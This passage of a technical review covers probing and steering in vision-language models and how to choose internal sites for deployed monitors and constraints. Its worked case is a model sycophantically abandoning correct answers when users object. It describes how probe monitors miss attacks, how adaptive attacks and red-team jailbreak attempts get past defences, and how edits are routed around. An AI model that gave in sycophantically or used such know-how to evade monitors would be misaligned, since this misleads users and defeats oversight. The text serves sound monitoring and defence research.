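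Leakage also limits what editing cross-attention can achieve. If the vector for "zebra" already represents a crossing, directing more attention to it will strengthen the crossing. Kaplan and colleagues instead encoded "standing zebra" separately and replaced the faulty vectors with the resulting ones. Their experiments change only the encoder's output, so they don't establish whether editing that output or cross-attention is better for other changes, such as altering one object without affecting the rest of the image.

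### Language models that accept images

Vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model in two main ways. Some add cross-attention layers to the language model, so the image vectors stay outside the decoder's residual stream, as in a translation system. A developer can block the image's influence by zeroing those layers.

The other design passes each image vector through a small network, the projector, and inserts the result into the prompt as if it were a token. Each image token then has its own residual stream, with keys and values in the cache, and all the methods for decoder-only models apply to it. The causal mask usually applies too, so if the image comes before the question, the image positions can't contain any information about the question.

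This matters for interpreting *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida, 2026). They asked three models with 13 to 32 billion parameters yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether the background was black or whether a marked part of a page was a title. They then trained linear probes at every layer to predict the correct answer. Probes on the average of the image tokens stayed close to chance (50 per cent), while probes on the last token were usually the most accurate. Because the image came before the question, an image token could encode the background colour but not whether "yes" was the right answer. The low score is therefore not evidence that the image tokens lack the information needed to answer.

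In all three models and all four tasks, the best probe, often at a middle layer, was more accurate than the model's own answer. Kawasaki and colleagues conclude that the models fail to express what they represent internally. The test's design may enlarge this gap. The probes learned from about 75,000 to 100,000 labelled examples per task, while the models received only an instruction. The researchers also kept only the questions that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, had answered wrongly, which removed 78 per cent of the original set.

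The probes might have succeeded on one task without the image. The task was to decide whether a picture contained a given word, and the false options were misreadings such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian", so a probe could learn to answer "no" to misspelled words. Running the same probes without the images would show how much this helped.

Kawasaki and colleagues also fine-tuned selected middle layers, which raised the accuracy of the answers and narrowed the gap more than fine-tuning every layer. This supports training middle layers, but it doesn't show that the original model used the direction the probe found.

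In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) tested directions by intervening. They connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only a projector with 50 million parameters. The combined model scored 56.8 per cent on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, compared with 42.3 per cent without the images.

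A linear probe on the projector's output could already separate the object in an image from its background with an AUROC of 0.96, and the language model's layers added at most 0.03. The information was therefore present from the start, but in a form that the logit lens could not read. At image tokens showing a dog, the logit lens ranked "dog" first only in the middle layers, which made it look as if the language model worked out the object itself. The Jacobian lens showed "dog" at those tokens from layer 12 of 78.

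Lee and colleagues tested whether the model used the Jacobian lens's direction for "cat" by adding it to the residual stream at the image tokens of dog pictures. The added vector was a fifth as long as the average stream vector there. They made this edit only while the model processed the prompt, and the cache carried its effect into the answer. The logit of "cat" overtook that of "dog" in at least 22 of 24 tests, and the written answers changed to "cat". The model still reported the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 tests.

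At the same strength, a random direction, the output matrix's vector for "cat", and the difference of means between cat and dog images each succeeded at most once in 24 tests. Adding the "cat" direction at the question's word positions never worked. For this model, success depended on both the direction and the position where it was added.

The same method failed on three smaller models, Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They named the animals correctly, but adding the direction changed at most 1 of 12 answers at any strength. The Jacobian lens also read their image tokens poorly, though Lee and colleagues note that a direction could sometimes identify the object and still have no effect when added. Lee and colleagues don't attribute the difference to size, because the Qwen3 models also come from another family and were trained differently. Computing directions separately for each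 image or position didn't help either. The paper did not test vectors trained directly to change the answer, so the smaller models may still be steerable at the image tokens.

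## Choosing a site for a deployed monitor or constraint

Adding a "cat" direction changed the answers of one model that accepts images but had almost no effect on three others. A site that worked in a published experiment may therefore not work in another model, so a developer has to test it there. How strict the test must be depends on whether the developer will use the site for a monitor or a constraint.

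A monitor estimates whether something is happening, and it can be wrong some of the time because a person or a larger model can check the cases it flags. A constraint has to prevent something on every input, whatever route the information takes through the model. A probe that misses 5 per cent of cases can be a good monitor, but the same failure rate makes an edit a poor constraint. If each attempt to get around the edit has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64 per cent.

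The choice of a site can follow six steps:

1. State what the system must detect or prevent, precisely enough for someone to label examples.
2. Shortlist sites that could hold the information in time, along with baselines that need no activations.
3. Compare them on held-out data that differs from the training data in the ways real use will.
4. If the aim is to intervene, test whether changing the site changes the behaviour.
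5. Measure side effects.
6. Repeat the tests after every change to the model or to the software that runs it.

For example, a developer might want to stop a decoder from abandoning correct answers when a user objects. The decoder has 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

### Stating the goal

The event to detect is a correct first answer, followed by an objection without evidence and then a wrong answer. Detecting every changed answer would include cases where the model rightly corrects itself. Suppose 1,000 users object, 700 of them to correct answers. The model abandons 140 of those correct answers, but it also corrects 120 of the 300 wrong ones. A perfect detector of changed answers would flag all 260 conversations, including the 120 corrections. Software that always kept the first answer would prevent the 140 errors but also block the 120 corrections.

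The developer can label this event only for questions with known answers. In deployment, the correct answer is unknown, so a constraint cannot refer to correctness. It could at most require that an objection without evidence never changes the answer, and the system would still need a way to judge which objections contain evidence.

### What each site costs

The table gives the storage for this model with two bytes per number and 16,384 neurons per layer.

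| Recording | Per token | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 8 KiB | 82 MB |
| Residual stream, 32 layers | 256 KiB | 2.6 GB |
| Head outputs before projection, 32 layers | 256 KiB | 2.6 GB |
| Neurons, 32 layers | 1 MiB | 10.5 GB |
| Attention weights, 1,024 heads | Grows with length | 102 GB |

The last figure leaves out the attention weights that the causal mask sets to zero. Storing the full square maps would take 205 GB. Doubling the text to 20,000 tokens doubles the other figures but quadruples the last one.

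A deployed monitor can discard activations after scoring them, so storage matters mainly for training. Activations from 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each take up 82 GB for one layer and 2.6 TB for all layers. Recording only one token per conversation reduces the total for all layers to 2.6 GB.

Computing the score takes little computation. A linear probe on all layers multiplies each of L × d numbers by a weight and sums the results, which takes about 2Ld operations per token. For this model that is 262,144 operations, compared with about 16 billion for the model itself if it has 8 billion parameters.

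Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B takes 377,000 operations, based on 46 layers and a width of 4,096. But the model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, according to Ji's *Gemma explained* (2025), so the probe would take about 667,000 operations. The parameter counts in the architecture section of the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) support the larger width, since dividing 1,416 million embedding parameters by a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens gives about 5,400. The figure of 46 layers matches the older Gemma 2 27B, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face. The correction doesn't change the argument, because running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, 12,000 times as many as the probe.

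Most of a monitor's computation therefore comes from the second check. If the worked case's probe sends 5 per cent of traffic to a classifier of that size, the classifier adds an average of 400 million operations per token, about 1,500 times as many as the probe uses. Probing all 32 layers instead of one adds only 254,000 operations. The larger probe offsets these extra operations if it reduces the share of traffic sent to the classifier by 0.003 percentage points.

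### Shortlisting sites

In the worked case, the last token before the second answer is one natural place to read. Attention at that position can draw on the question, the first answer and the objection, and a probe there can raise an alarm before the model replies. But the attention heads may not have copied the relevant information to that position, and last-token probes did poorly at detecting high-stakes conversations. The shortlist should therefore also include the tokens of the second answer. At both places, the developer can compare probes on single layers, on all layers together and on the outputs of the attention heads.

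Two baselines need no activations. One is a classifier that reads the conversation text, and the other is the probability the model gave its first answer. A probe that only detects low confidence adds nothing to that probability.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much information probes add to output confidence. He trained linear probes on the residual stream to predict the model's loss at each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. He then calculated the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for the top token's probability and the length of the stream vector. These controls removed an average of 60 per cent of the raw correlation across 14 models. The table shows the remaining correlation in five models.

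| Model | Layers | Heads | Width | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.313 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.093 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 |

The first three models have the same shape as the worked case, so shape alone does not determine how readable the signal is. In Llama 3.1 8B, no layer scored above 0.12, so choosing a different layer would not have helped.

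The Pythia models share a training recipe, so comparisons among them are more informative. Three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads scored between 0.10 and 0.11, while six other models scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Pythia 1.4B scored 0.31 early in training but later lost most of this signal, even as its predictions improved.

Carmichael attributes the loss to the combination of 24 layers and 16 heads, but his statistical test is weak support. It gives p = 0.036, or 1 in 28, because the two low-scoring sizes differ more from the rest than any other of the 28 possible pairs of the eight model sizes. The two lowest scores in any set of eight would pass that test. The two sizes also share a layer count and a head count, which does need explaining. One other pair does too, so a random pair would match 1 time in 14. A repeat of the 1.4B run on deduplicated data also scored low, which makes chance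 a less likely explanation, but the suite cannot separate the effect of depth from that of head count.

A low score on this measure does not rule out monitoring something else. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.091, yet steering heads reduced sycophancy most clearly in that model. A high score also would not show that a probe can detect false answers. Carmichael's probes were close to chance on fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.57 in three models. The developer therefore has to measure readability for the intended event on the intended model.

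### Comparing sites on new kinds of data

A random split of the conversations would put near-copies of the same objection in both the training and test sets. It is better to hold out whole categories, such as medical questions, objections that cite an authority, or conversations in another language. Performance can vary widely between categories. In the Gemini results, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 3 per cent of attacks in long prompts, but 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns and 42 per cent of those that another model had rewritten as stories.

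They also trained each design from 100 random starting points. Keeping the start with the best validation score, rather than a typical one, lowered the weighted test error by 0.3 percentage points for the median design. Replacing the mean-pooled linear probe with the best design lowered it by 3.9 points, so time is better spent trying several designs than many starting points.

If the model seldom gives in, there will be few examples of it doing so. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either equally few negatives or all the negatives they had. One task was to detect spam emails using Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 negatives available. The other, closer to the worked case, was to detect answers in which Llama-3.3-70B gave in to pressure and contradicted what it had said when asked neutrally,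 with 340 negatives available.

The extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best designs by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. When probes trained on 1 to 10 spam emails classified text messages instead, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the detection rate at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate by 3.1 points.

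On the spam task, doubling the number of positive examples with messages written by GPT-4o-mini helped the probes about as much as doubling it with real messages. Increasing the number ten- or twentyfold with synthetic messages made the probes worse, possibly because they learned the style of those messages.

Tyagi and Heimersheim read a single layer of each model, so their results do not help with choosing a layer. Comparing layers can easily mislead when there are few positive examples. With 5 held-out positives and many negatives, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.13. If the probes' errors were independent, the best of 32 useless probes would score about 0.76 with 5 positives and 0.56 with 100. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the best score would be less inflated than this, but a developer with a handful of positives should still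 fix the layer in advance or average the scores from several layers.

### Verdicts that change with the server

The same probe can classify the same conversation differently depending on how a server runs the model. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the sum depends slightly on the order of addition. That order can change with the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Number formats with fewer digits also round more coarsely.

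In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes that classified spam or the sentiment of film reviews from the residual streams of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. He trained each probe under one configuration and ran it under others, using batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats. The table compares the verdicts of final-layer probes on the same example in two runs. The middle columns separate examples by whether the two runs generated the same tokens at the recorded positions.

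| Token read | All verdicts changed | Same text | Different text | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

When rounding changes a verdict, it usually does so by changing which of two nearly tied tokens the model generates next, so the probe scores a different text. It seldom changes a verdict directly. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1 per cent of cases. By the 20th token, the two runs differed in 25 per cent of cases. With four-byte numbers, changing only the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

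Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy because gains and losses cancel, so a developer should compare verdicts example by example. In the worked case, Khatri's results favour reading the last token before the second answer. A monitor on the answer would need either software whose results do not depend on batch size or a second pass over the finished text under fixed settings. Stability is a weaker reason to prefer one layer over another, since deeper blocks were only 1.6 times as noisy as block 3.

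The tasks were easy and the batches were small. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive because they have to work at low false-alarm rates on harder data.

One configuration failed completely because Gemma-3-4B produced activations too large for float16, a two-byte format whose largest number is 65,504. As a result, 80 per cent of the stored values were invalid. A monitor should report an error when it reads an invalid value. In most programming languages, checking whether such a value exceeds a threshold returns "false", so the monitor could otherwise fail to flag any input.

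### Testing an edit and its side effects

An intervention, unlike a monitor, needs a causal test. For the worked case, the developer can patch activations from conversations where the model held firm into ones where it gave in, and rank heads and layers by their effect on the answer. The developer can then steer at the highest-ranked sites, trying the same number of strengths at each and including random directions of the same length for comparison.

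The final test needs more questions than many published comparisons use. Suppose the unedited model abandons 20 per cent of its correct answers and the edit reduces this to 15 per cent. If the two groups are independent, each condition needs about 900 initially correct answers to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Using the same questions in both conditions usually reduces the number needed.

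The results should also include questions the model first answered wrongly. In the example of 1,000 objections, 680 users end up with a correct answer, because the model keeps 560 correct answers and corrects 120 wrong ones. An edit that halves the number of correct answers abandoned to 70, but also halves the corrections to 60, raises the total only to 690. The developer should also test whether the model still accepts valid evidence, and whether its general knowledge, fluency and refusals have changed.

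### After an update

Steering vectors need retesting after a model update, as the transfers between Qwen models showed. Monitors do too, because an update can leave a probe's ranking of conversations unchanged but make its threshold wrong. Suppose the scores of harmless conversations follow a normal distribution and the threshold allows 1 per cent false alarms. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the AUROC stays the same but false alarms rise to 3.4 per cent. Running a fixed set of conversations through both versions would reveal the shift.

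A site can change between versions of a model. Gemma 3 computes keys and values with separate matrices, but according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), all but the two smallest Gemma 4 models reuse the keys as values in the layers that attend to the whole text. An intervention designed to change only the cached values has no separate target in those layers. Editing the shared vector can change both how much attention a token receives and what other positions copy from it.

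### What a constraint would need

If an objection without evidence must never change the answer, testing cannot establish that an edit meets this requirement. An edit that works in all 10,000 randomly chosen test conversations probably fails in fewer than 0.03 per cent of similar ones, but people who want to defeat it will not choose their inputs at random.

The evidence suggests that relying on a single site is risky. When researchers removed GPT-2's name-mover heads, backup heads took over. Information blocked at one position can arrive through another, and later layers may recompute what an edit removed from an earlier one.

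Monitors that combine several sites have limits too. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues uses a probe on all layers and a separate classifier. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions, but none that worked on all eight. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

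Guarantees are possible where the architecture or the surrounding software closes every route. The table compares the options for the worked case.

| Measure | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steering or ablation at one internal site | Nothing about the answer on untested inputs | The objection acts through other heads, positions or layers |
| Blocking attention to the objection from all later positions, in every layer | The answer does not depend on the objection's content | The model cannot use valid evidence, and may still change its answer |
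| Asking the question again in a new conversation | The answer does not depend on the objection at all | The same two problems |
| Allowing only the first answer's token at the output | The model repeats that token | The text that follows may contradict it |

The output logits are the only site in the table that every generated token must pass through. A constraint there can enforce properties that software can check token by token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. It cannot control what a free-form answer means, because the model can express the same meaning in many ways. Blocking attention can also constrain meaning, but it must be applied in every layer and at every later position. Neither method shows that a constraint on meaning can work at a single site inside the network.

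For the worked case, combining a monitor with a second check is more practical. A probe on all layers reads the last token before the second answer. If the probe raises an alarm, the system asks the question again in a new conversation and compares the new answer with the second one. If the two disagree, a larger model checks the objection for evidence before the user sees a reply.
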